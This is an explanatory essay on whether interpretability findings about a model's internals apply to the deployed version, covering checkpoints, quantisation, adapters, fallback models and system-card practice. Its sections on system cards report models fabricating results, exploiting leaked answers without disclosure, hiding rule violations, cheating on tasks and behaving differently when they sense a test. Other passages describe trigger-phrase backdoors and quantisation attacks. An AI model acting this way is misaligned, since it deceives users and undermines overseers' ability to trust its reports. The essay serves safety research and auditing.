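# Ensuring that safety findings about a model's internals apply to the version deployed

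## What is examined and what is deployed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its architecture sets the order of operations, and its weights, billions of numbers learned in training, determine what those operations produce. Interpretability researchers study this computation directly instead of judging a model only by its answers. They record the numbers inside the model as it processes a text and use them to draw conclusions about safety, for example that a detector of harmful requests works, or that a search for hidden goals found none.

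A safety finding about a model's internals rests on measurements of one set of weights, and users may well get a different set. Developers often keep training the model after it is examined. They also compress it to run it more cheaply, let customers adapt it, and put it inside a service that can send a request to a different model. The finding is of little use to those users unless someone can show that it applies to what they are using.

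### One model from pretraining to service

Olmo 3's development is easy to trace because the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of varied text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Finally, the model trains on long documents, for 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on its size, so that it can handle longer texts. The result is the base model, which continues texts but has not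 been trained as an assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first fine-tuned the base model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Each step changes the weights. The team ran each step several times with different settings and made three variants from the same base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one for research on reinforcement learning. It later continued the reinforcement learning and released the result as Olmo 3.1. A checkpoint, or "snapshot", is the set of weights saved at one point in training, so an examiner who writes "Olmo 3 32B" could mean any of many checkpoints. Most developers publish far less than the Olmo team. Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open model from China, has no released base model,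 as Ettinger and colleagues note. The choice of checkpoint also matters inside companies, and Anthropic has run at least one internal examination on an early snapshot.

Even with open models, it is easy to misidentify a model's parent. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 released checkpoints from seven model families, with a base model and two later stages from each. The InternLM2 family has two candidates for the base model. The fine-tune came from only one of them, and the other had extra pretraining. In the SmolLM2 family, the parent listed in the fine-tune's release is a checkpoint with an 8k context (room for about 8,000 tokens of text), but the base model in the comparison is the endpoint that the developers published.

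Unlike the earlier steps, which alter what the model learned, serving it can alter only the number format. A computer can store a weight with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Training already uses several formats. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the checkpoint file holds 32-bit weights, and the software derives from them the 16-bit and 8-bit copies used for arithmetic. Companies that serve a model often quantise it, or convert it to a smaller format, to save memory and money. Examiners also quantise models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a study of detectors for harmful requests, Tsatsos (2026) loaded the largest models in 4-bit form so that they would fit in memory. An examiner may therefore study a quantised copy of a model that is served in its original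 format.

A customer may then want the model to write in a house style or follow a company's procedures. An inexpensive way to do this is to train an adapter, usually a LoRA, which is a small set of extra weights added while the original weights stay unchanged. The operator can merge the adapter into the model, which produces a new weights file, or keep it separate and apply it at run time. If the adapter is kept separate, the original file stays bit-for-bit identical, but the model's computation changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, lists quantisation, run-time adapters, merged adapters and adapters trained on an already quantised model as routine changes, and notes that operators commonly leave their safety detectors frozen through all of them.

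Companies also replace the weights behind a model name without changing the name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). By then ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, according to the software developer Simon Willison's commentary on OpenAI's account (Willison, 2025). OpenAI also offers programmers a name, "chat-latest", that refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four new snapshots under that name between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to change the weights behind an existing identifier that programmers use, and to release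 each new version under a new identifier.

That promise covers the weights, but the same document warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next token) can change, which sometimes causes minor differences in behaviour. The differences can also be larger. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate bugs, in infrastructure, routing and the compilation of the model for its hardware, made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models encoded images, three days after releasing them. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

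A single name can cover several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, that model has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and in most Claude applications an older model answers the queries that trigger them (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Conversely, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be two names for the same set of weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, calls the two identical apart from the safeguards. Anthropic's wording does not establish this, since two models can share capabilities without sharing every weight.

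Users interact with a deployed system, which includes the weights, adapters, number format, classifiers, fallback models, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's). Examinations often leave out the system prompt and chat template. Tsatsos fed all prompts in as raw text so that base models and their successors would see exactly the same tokens. That is sensible for a comparison, but users of a chat model never interact with it without its template.

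### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations depend on both the text and the model's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, so any change to the weights can shift every activation that a researcher has learned to interpret.

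A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher collects prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, records the activation x for each at a chosen layer, and fits a list of coefficients w and an offset b. A new prompt's score is w·x + b, the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus the offset. The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is zero, where the probe's estimated probability of "harmful" is one half.

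Here is an invented example with three numbers in place of 4,096. Let w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A request for help with a poisoning produces the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1) and scores 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process produces (0.5, 1, 0.4) and scores 1 − 1 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the poisoning request but not the computer question. Suppose a fine-tune then lowers the first number of every activation by 1.2. Both scores drop by 2.4, to −0.4 and −3.2, so the probe flags neither.

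The harmful prompt still scores higher than the harmless one. AUROC, a common measure of detectors, is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, and on these two prompts it is perfect before and after the fine-tune. But the detector's operating point, meaning the rates of hits and false alarms at the threshold actually set, has collapsed. If the fine-tune had instead added (1, 2, 0) to every activation, the scores would not have changed, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A probe's scores change only when the activations shift along its coefficients, as Tsatsos explains, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

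Probes need little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and companies have begun to rely on them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their results for the probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to the model's answer as the model produces it.

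Unlike a probe, which is trained to detect something chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of many thousands of entries and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the entries features, and many match something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Adding a steering direction to the activations during a run, or removing it, can change what the model does, for instance whether it refuses. One way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

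### Four kinds of finding

With these tools researchers arrive at findings of four kinds, and the differences matter once the model changes.

Some findings are about a tool, for example that a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts. Such a claim is about a specific probe and checkpoint together, on a particular kind of input. It can fail when the inputs change, even if the weights don't. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. After a model update, anyone with the activations and a labelled test set can measure the probe again.

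Other findings are that something is present, for example that the model has a feature for deception, or that its activations carry the difference between a harmful and a harmless request. One clear instance establishes such a claim. The claim is also more likely to hold after the model changes than a claim about a tool is. When Duan fine-tuned models, the old probes deteriorated, but new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance. The activations still contained the information, along a different direction from the one the old probes read.

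A claim about mechanism, that a certain internal part causes a behaviour, is stronger. The evidence comes from intervention. For example, removing a direction stops refusals and adding it causes them. Whether a mechanism survives further training seems to depend on the case. Tsatsos cites Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that the same components track which object has which property before and after fine-tuning, though they work more strongly afterwards. However, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that some post-training methods give a model a distinct mechanism for refusal.

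The fourth kind of finding is that examiners looked for a hidden goal, or for a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger), and found none. A safety case often needs this kind of finding most, but it is also the most fragile. Unlike a claim of presence, which one example can establish, a claim of absence covers every input and every part of the model, including those that nobody examined. Even on the original checkpoint, it is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it.

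Further training can also make a finding of absence false, by adding what was missing while leaving everything else in place. Suppose examiners clear a checkpoint, and someone then fine-tunes it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase occurs, mixing in enough ordinary examples to preserve its other behaviour. On prompts without the phrase, the activations hardly change. The probe for harmful requests scores as before, the features in the dictionary are still there, and removing the refusal direction still stops refusals. Those three findings would still pass a retest, but the finding of absence, which was true of the earlier checkpoint, is now false. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when nobody intends harm. Duan cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on its own weakened a model's safety training.

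Showing that an update was small does not establish that earlier safety findings still apply. Tsatsos compared some checkpoints produced by reinforcement learning with the base model and found their activations almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 on each prompt (1 would mean exactly the same direction). A probe built for one should work on the other with little trouble. But this result covers only the prompts tested, and a backdoor trigger is designed to be a prompt that testers would not think to try.

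### Identity and transfer

Relying on a finding about a deployed model raises two questions. The first, identity, is whether the deployed model is the same one that researchers examined. Answering it involves records, files and machines, and many of the useful tools come from software security, such as digests, which are short fingerprints that show whether two files are the same. The second question, transfer, is whether the finding still holds if the models differ. This has to be tested by experiment. Duan expresses the transfer question in symbols for probes. Here φ_M(x) is the activation that model M produces on a prompt x, and h is a probe trained on such activations. An update turns M into M′. The original test measured how well h(φ_M(x)) predicts the label, but the service computes h(φ_M′(x)), and nothing guarantees that the two agree.

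Evidence that a company has the same file that was examined does not show that the findings still apply once the file is altered. *ReQOR* (2026) studies attacks in which someone publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user compresses it by quantisation. Depending on the attack, the compressed copy inserts the attacker's content into its answers, refuses harmless requests, or fulfils harmful ones that the original refused. A company could download such a model, confirm bit for bit that it has the file examiners cleared, and then compress it with a standard tool, as many users do. The examiners' finding would be correct for the original file but wrong for the compressed model the company runs.

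Good evidence that a safety finding transfers between models can still leave open which model is deployed. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to models derived from each, including the developers' own chat models. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. This result is somewhat reassuring for a customer who rents one of those chat models from a hosting company, but the customer cannot learn from it whether the host runs the published weights, a 4-bit copy, or its own fine-tune under the same name.

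## What safety reports say about the version examined

Outsiders usually learn what a company found inside its model from the system card, a technical report that developers publish with a model about its testing, risks and safeguards. The cover lists one or two models, but the results can come from several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has enough detail to distinguish many of those versions.

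According to Section 1.4 of the card, results come from the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. Some exceptions involve a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which Anthropic used for automated tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. A model trained to refuse such requests would often refuse the test questions. Outside testers may also get different iterations of the model, with or without harmlessness training.

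The default works only if every exception is labeled, which is hard in a document of more than 200 pages. Anthropic says at the start of the model welfare chapter that all the chapter's evaluations were of the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But the chapter also covers consultations with checkpoints during post-training and signs of distress during training, which can't have involved the final snapshot alone. The subheadings make this slip easy to spot. It would be harder to catch in a chapter about internals, because readers can't tell from a printed activation or feature which checkpoint it came from.

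### Inside an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1

Section 6.6.1, on the model's internals, is one of the labelled exceptions. Anthropic wanted evidence about the model's intentions that didn't depend on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation at one token in ordinary English. Like other autoencoders, an NLA learns to compress its input into a short form and rebuild the input from it, and here the short form is the English description. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes the core idea as training Claude to explain its own activations.

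Anthropic started from transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. An investigator built on Claude read them, using the NLA to look for places where the activations seemed to contain something the model had not expressed in words or behaviour. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. A five-point rating recorded how informative the decoded state was about the model's motivations.

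In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two candidate strategies. It had no tool for running code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". At those tokens, the NLA produced phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The lack of a tool is enough to show that the model fabricated the result. The NLA output adds evidence that the activations represented that no run had taken place, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

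In the other worked example, the model behaved well over many simulated months of conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting they turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned graders, but at several tokens the NLA described a graded exercise, in one place as a "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role play or a consistency test. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well when its activations represent a test may behave differently when they don't.

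Anthropic lists eight more patterns. In one, the model left out a caveat that was represented as important in its activations. In another, it complied with a request although the NLA suggested it had recognised the request as a test of whether it would refuse. Sometimes it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when the readout suggested it had already decided. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with earlier models and judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern (roughly, a sign that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend).

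The transcripts came mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and the activations came entirely from it. If a different snapshot wrote a transcript, Anthropic must have run that text through the early snapshot to get the activations. The NLA would then have described how the early snapshot represented the text, which can differ from what the other snapshot computed while writing it.

If the NLA's readings were accurate, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 sometimes had internal states like these. But in April, Anthropic warned that a closely related tool's output could include made-up details, and said it considered a concept solidly established when it appeared consistently in that output, especially at several tokens. The two worked examples come close to that standard. Readers can't tell how often these states occurred, because the investigator worked through transcripts that monitoring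 had already flagged as concerning.

The reader also cannot conclude that the released model has the same states. Many of them probably survived, since Anthropic had seen similar patterns in earlier models and the last stretch of training is unlikely to have removed them all. But this is an inference from similar models, and it doesn't replace a measurement of the released weights. The finding that nothing pointed to serious misalignment applies less reliably to the released model than the individual examples do. It is a claim of absence, and it doesn't cover the transcripts that monitoring did not flag or the effects of any training after the snapshot.

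Behavioural results from the final snapshot supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed work less often than earlier models did. However, when the answer to a coding task had leaked into the files, 70.1% of the time the final snapshot used it without telling the user. These results describe the released weights but don't show whether the activations at those moments resembled the "fabrication" readouts from the early snapshot. Anthropic would have to rerun the NLA analysis on the final snapshot to find out.

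### Two services, one set of weights, and the fallback models

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Its wording about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not made clear whether the same was true of them. A finding about the weights in the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1 therefore applies to the weights in Fable 5.1 without a test of transfer. However, even an analysis of that snapshot would describe only part of what a Fable user interacts with.

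Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of Fable 5.1's classifiers for vetted users. When a classifier triggers, it can end the conversation or switch it to an older model. After a switch, a single conversation can contain answers from two sets of weights. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the fallbacks were the same two Opus models that Fable 5.2 falls back to, and Opus 5 also covered AI research.

Anthropic repeated its automated behavioural audit with these measures switched on to see how the whole system behaves. In the audit, an investigator model tests the model in a wide range of scenarios and scores its behaviour. The standard audit included about 4,100 investigations per model, and the audit with safeguards included about 720. Fable 5.1 ran with every classifier and with fallbacks. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, and its remaining classifiers could block a conversation but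 not pass it to another model.

Fallbacks made several of Fable 5.1's scores slightly worse, because when it handed over to an older, less aligned model, that model's actions counted towards the system's overall score. Anthropic points out that the older model is also less able to help a wrongdoer, and that at such low scores, categories like cooperation with misuse mostly measure willingness to give slight help. Mythos 5.1 scored a little higher for prohibited cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing classifiers. The two products have the same weights, so any real difference between them in this audit comes from the safeguards, and examining the weights alone would have missed it.

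Most sessions never reach a fallback. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement of the previous generation, that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and it later reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1. That average is a poor guide for security researchers and biologists, because their ordinary questions fall in the areas the classifiers monitor. A finding about the internals of Mythos 5.1 could therefore leave out the model that answers many of their questions.

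### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also uses the default of "final snapshot unless otherwise stated". The findings about internals are again the exception, and this time they involve more versions. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, of a snapshot from post-training. It separately trained "an earlier version" of Mythos Preview to put activations into words. It then ran its analyses on "a variety of different early versions" and cautioned that their behaviour might not fully represent the final model.

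This kind of finding depends on two checkpoints, the one researchers used to build the tool and the one they examined with it. A dictionary of features learned from one checkpoint may fit the next one poorly, and only testing can show whether it does. A report that named only the examined checkpoint would hide this source of error.

Anthropic also tried to follow mechanisms through training. It took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most from base to final, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. Anthropic then looked for features that could explain these changes, but found this difficult, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training. A feature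 could be present in two snapshots but influence behaviour differently in each. This is a reason not to assume that a mechanism found early works the same way in the release, although the evidence spans all of post-training and so gives no estimate for two snapshots taken a week apart.

The card is most useful where Anthropic pairs an early finding with a statement about the final version. Its researchers studied rare cases in which an early version broke a rule, represented the act internally as a violation, and then took steps to hide it. Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in the final version. It is less certain about reckless and destructive actions, which it believes became much milder and rarer. Both statements are based on behaviour, so neither establishes that the internal states behind the early cases are gone.

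Safety reports can even get the names of models wrong. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two model names in the card and removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

Version labels also affect comparisons between models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in the spring and found that it generally did better than "an early checkpoint" of Mythos Preview. Shortening this to "Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview" changes the baseline.

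Findings about Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, need the same care. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the system card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to score transcripts from the behavioural audit. The forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the method and results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge model rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

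cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The comparison is also weaker if the snapshots come from different stages of training. If Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 early and Mythos 5.2 late, for example, part of the eight-point rise could reflect the stage of training, and the two released models might differ by more or less than that.

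One snapshot of Mythos 5.2 does have a name. In November METR (2026) published observations dated 23 September, 47 days before the release, and explained that a fuller METR assessment refers to the same snapshot as "Model 3 Early". Readers can use that label to match the two METR documents, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's scores for evaluation awareness. METR was judging the model's ability to do AI research, through ordinary programming access and with some information from Anthropic, so readers can't tell from its label whether the 43% describes an early snapshot or the released weights.

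### OpenAI's o1 and the other companies

The best-known dispute over this problem was about capabilities. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, together with a system card. Readers noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, the trial version from earlier that year. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantised the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. According to the blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. OpenAI had run its tests for dangerous capabilities, which it calls preparedness evaluations, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

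Roon's defence was that these tests exist to certify that a model isn't dangerous, and that the released o1 was better than the scores implied. The blogger saw the second point as the main problem. To rule out a dangerous ability, a company needs an upper limit on what the model can do. A score from a weaker checkpoint gives a lower limit, and the more the final model improved, the less the score rules out. The blogger sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December, asking which results reflected the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later. The blogger was less sure about the outside tests, assuming from METR's strong results that METR had worked with the full o1 but unable to confirm it.

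With internals, it is harder to predict whether findings from an early snapshot will overstate or understate problems in the deployed model. A problem may be worse in the snapshot, as Anthropic believes was the case with the destructive actions of Mythos Preview. Later training may also introduce a problem that the snapshot lacks, and task cheating did increase between the base model and the final one.

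Readers can find the default and the main exceptions in Anthropic's 2026 cards. According to the blogger, people had to learn about o1's earlier checkpoint from an employee's posts. This is an improvement for readers, but the comparison is between two companies, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI's practice has changed.

A review from the Norwegian research institute Simula compares the companies more directly, though on other points. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. According to the review, Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies about comparisons with competitors and about contamination, meaning test material that had leaked into training data. The summary doesn't rank how well the companies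 identify checkpoints or describe work on internals, and a company that is open about contamination may not be open about checkpoints.

Two of the reviewers' criticisms concern versions. Some of Anthropic's strongest results depended on configurations that the public API does not offer, so outsiders could not repeat them on the system that customers use. Simula reports similar practices across the industry. The reviewers also objected to a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without notice to users. A customer could have had the right weights and a correct card for them but still received answers that the published scores did not reflect.

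### Why laboratories examine early snapshots

Limited time is an obvious reason to study an earlier snapshot. Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. In those weeks it also had to finish the model and the rest of its testing. Researchers need a snapshot before they can train a sparse autoencoder on it, and they need the trained autoencoder before they can begin the analysis. If they waited for the final weights, they would have to delay the release or hurry the work.

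Early analysis also lets the developer fix the problems it finds. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to help find the training data responsible. During the training of Mythos Preview, they monitored features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. One flagged transcript revealed a faulty exercise that required the model to delete files but gave it no tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way, though it never trained the model directly on the feature readings.

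Misbehaviour was also more common in the early versions, so researchers had more of it to study. Some of the destructive actions that Anthropic analysed happened in its own employees' coding sessions, so an early version was already the deployed model for staff.

These are good reasons to start early, but not to stop there. If the analysis succeeds and the developer fixes the fault, the finding no longer describes the model the public gets. The developer can remedy this with little extra work by keeping the transcripts and running at least some of them through the final snapshot. The tools may need adjusting first, but the slow work of finding and interpreting the cases is already done.

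### What a report would have to record

An outsider can match a finding to a version only if the report includes the details below. Each example comes from a published document, though no single analysis described here includes all of these details.

| Field | Why it is needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint examined, with a unique name, date and training stage | "Early snapshot" fits many checkpoints | METR links "Model 3 Early" to its tests of Mythos 5.2 |
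| Version that wrote the texts and version that produced the activations | The two can differ | Mythos 5.1: transcripts mostly, activations all, from an early snapshot |
| Tool, layer, and the checkpoint used to build the tool | A tool built on one version may misread another | Mythos Preview: sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a post-training snapshot |
| Choice and number of inputs | Hand-picked cases give no rate | Mythos 5.1: transcripts that monitoring had flagged |
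| Variant and number format | Helpful-only and quantised copies are different models | Mythos 5.1: helpful-only version for some weapons tests |
| System prompt, chat template, classifiers and fallbacks during the test | They affect what users receive | Mythos 5.1: separate audit with safeguards on |
| Later training, and any repeat on the final checkpoint | Later training can remove a problem or add one | Mythos Preview: cover-ups in early versions, none seen in the final one |
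| Product names and identifiers that use the final weights, with dates | Customers know the product name, not the checkpoint | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: identical weights |

A company can publish all of this without releasing its weights or training data. A checkpoint's name can be as uninformative as "Model 3 Early", as long as the company uses it only for that checkpoint and every time it mentions that checkpoint. Outsiders would still have to trust that the name matches the weights, unless an auditor inside the company checks its records or the company publishes a signed statement with a digest of the weights file.

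## How fine-tuning changes a model's internal features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of compute to train, so researchers would like to reuse one after each model update, as Anthropic did across early versions of Mythos Preview. Whether this works depends on how the update changes the model's features. Most of the evidence comes from open models, where researchers can compare a base model with the chat model made from it.

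### Training an SAE and moving it to another model

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, which has one entry per feature and is almost all zeros. The decoder rebuilds the activation from z. In a common design, the TopK SAE, the two steps are:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus an offset. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the total size of z. With either method, researchers name each feature only after training, by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

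To test transfer, researchers freeze an SAE trained on the base model and give it activations from the chat model. One measure of success is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For the other measure, researchers replace the activation with x̂ during a run, let the later layers continue from it, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. The prediction loss L is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

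loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Later work builds on experiments from 2024 with three pairs of small models, each a base model and its chat version. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, then swapped them. The table shows how both SAEs performed on the chat model's activations for general text.

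| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base model | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |
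| Gemma v1 2B Instruct | base model | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |

On Mistral, the base SAE looks almost as good as the chat model's own SAE by loss recovered, but clearly worse by variance explained. Part of the reason is that loss recovered uses a very weak baseline, in which a middle layer's activations are replaced with zeros, raising the model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. With the base SAE the loss is 1.80, so the score is (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%. Compared with the untouched model, the base SAE adds 0.10 to the loss and the chat SAE adds 0.08, which makes the difference between them easier to see.

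Variance explained counts every error in the reconstruction, including errors in directions that don't affect later layers, while loss recovered counts only errors that make predictions worse on the test text. On Qwen, the two measures give opposite rankings of the SAEs. The base SAE recovered more of the loss but explained 17 points less of the variance.

A high percentage of recovered loss can hide real damage on the text that users see. In a test on Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base SAE still recovered 97.42% of the loss, but the loss tripled, from 0.16 to 0.49. With the chat model's own SAE, the loss was only slightly lower, at 0.46. Both measures are also averages, so a feature that matters in one conversation in ten thousand hardly affects them.

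A good reconstruction also doesn't establish that the features mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that have some parts frozen at random values. The frozen versions came close to the ordinary ones in reconstruction and in automated scores for how interpretable their features are.

Transfer failed outright in two ways in the 2024 experiments. First, fewer than 1% of activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks, were extremely large, and an SAE from the other model could not reconstruct them. The table leaves them out. With them included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance on Mistral's chat model. Training the SAE on 5 million tokens beyond the original 800 million largely fixed this, raising the figure to 65.4%. Second, transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. Its chat weights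 are unusually far from its base weights, a warning sign that anyone with both files could have seen before running the test.

### The same features in different places

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test on six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion weights), Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). They trained SAEs at three depths of each base model on 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, of which 100 fired at a time.

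They then changed the text and the model separately. Replacing web text with real chat conversations raised the base model's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. Most of the total loss of 7% to 8% therefore came from the new text, so an examiner who moves from web text to conversations would lose some accuracy even if the model never changed. The loss was very small for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap might be wider with equal training.

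Perhaps base SAEs transfer simply because chat training hardly moves the activations. To test this, the team ran the same web text through both models and kept only the tokens where the two activations pointed in clearly different directions (a cosine similarity below 0.9). That was 17% of tokens in the middle layers and 13% in the early and late ones. On those tokens they calculated two ratios:

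explained ratio = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

intersection ratio = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

MSE is the mean squared error, and F is the set of features that fire on a token. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 features fire in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means the models share about 18 of them, and 0.5 means they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay relevant after fine-tuning but fire in different places or with different strength.

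This is good evidence that a base SAE can still describe a chat model. It is weaker evidence that chat training adds no new features, because an SAE trained on the base model has no feature for something the chat model learned later. Anything new would be in the SAE's reconstruction error. The intersection ratio also needs a baseline, which the paper does not give. Even a random shift of the same size would replace some of the 100 features, because the weakest are easily displaced.

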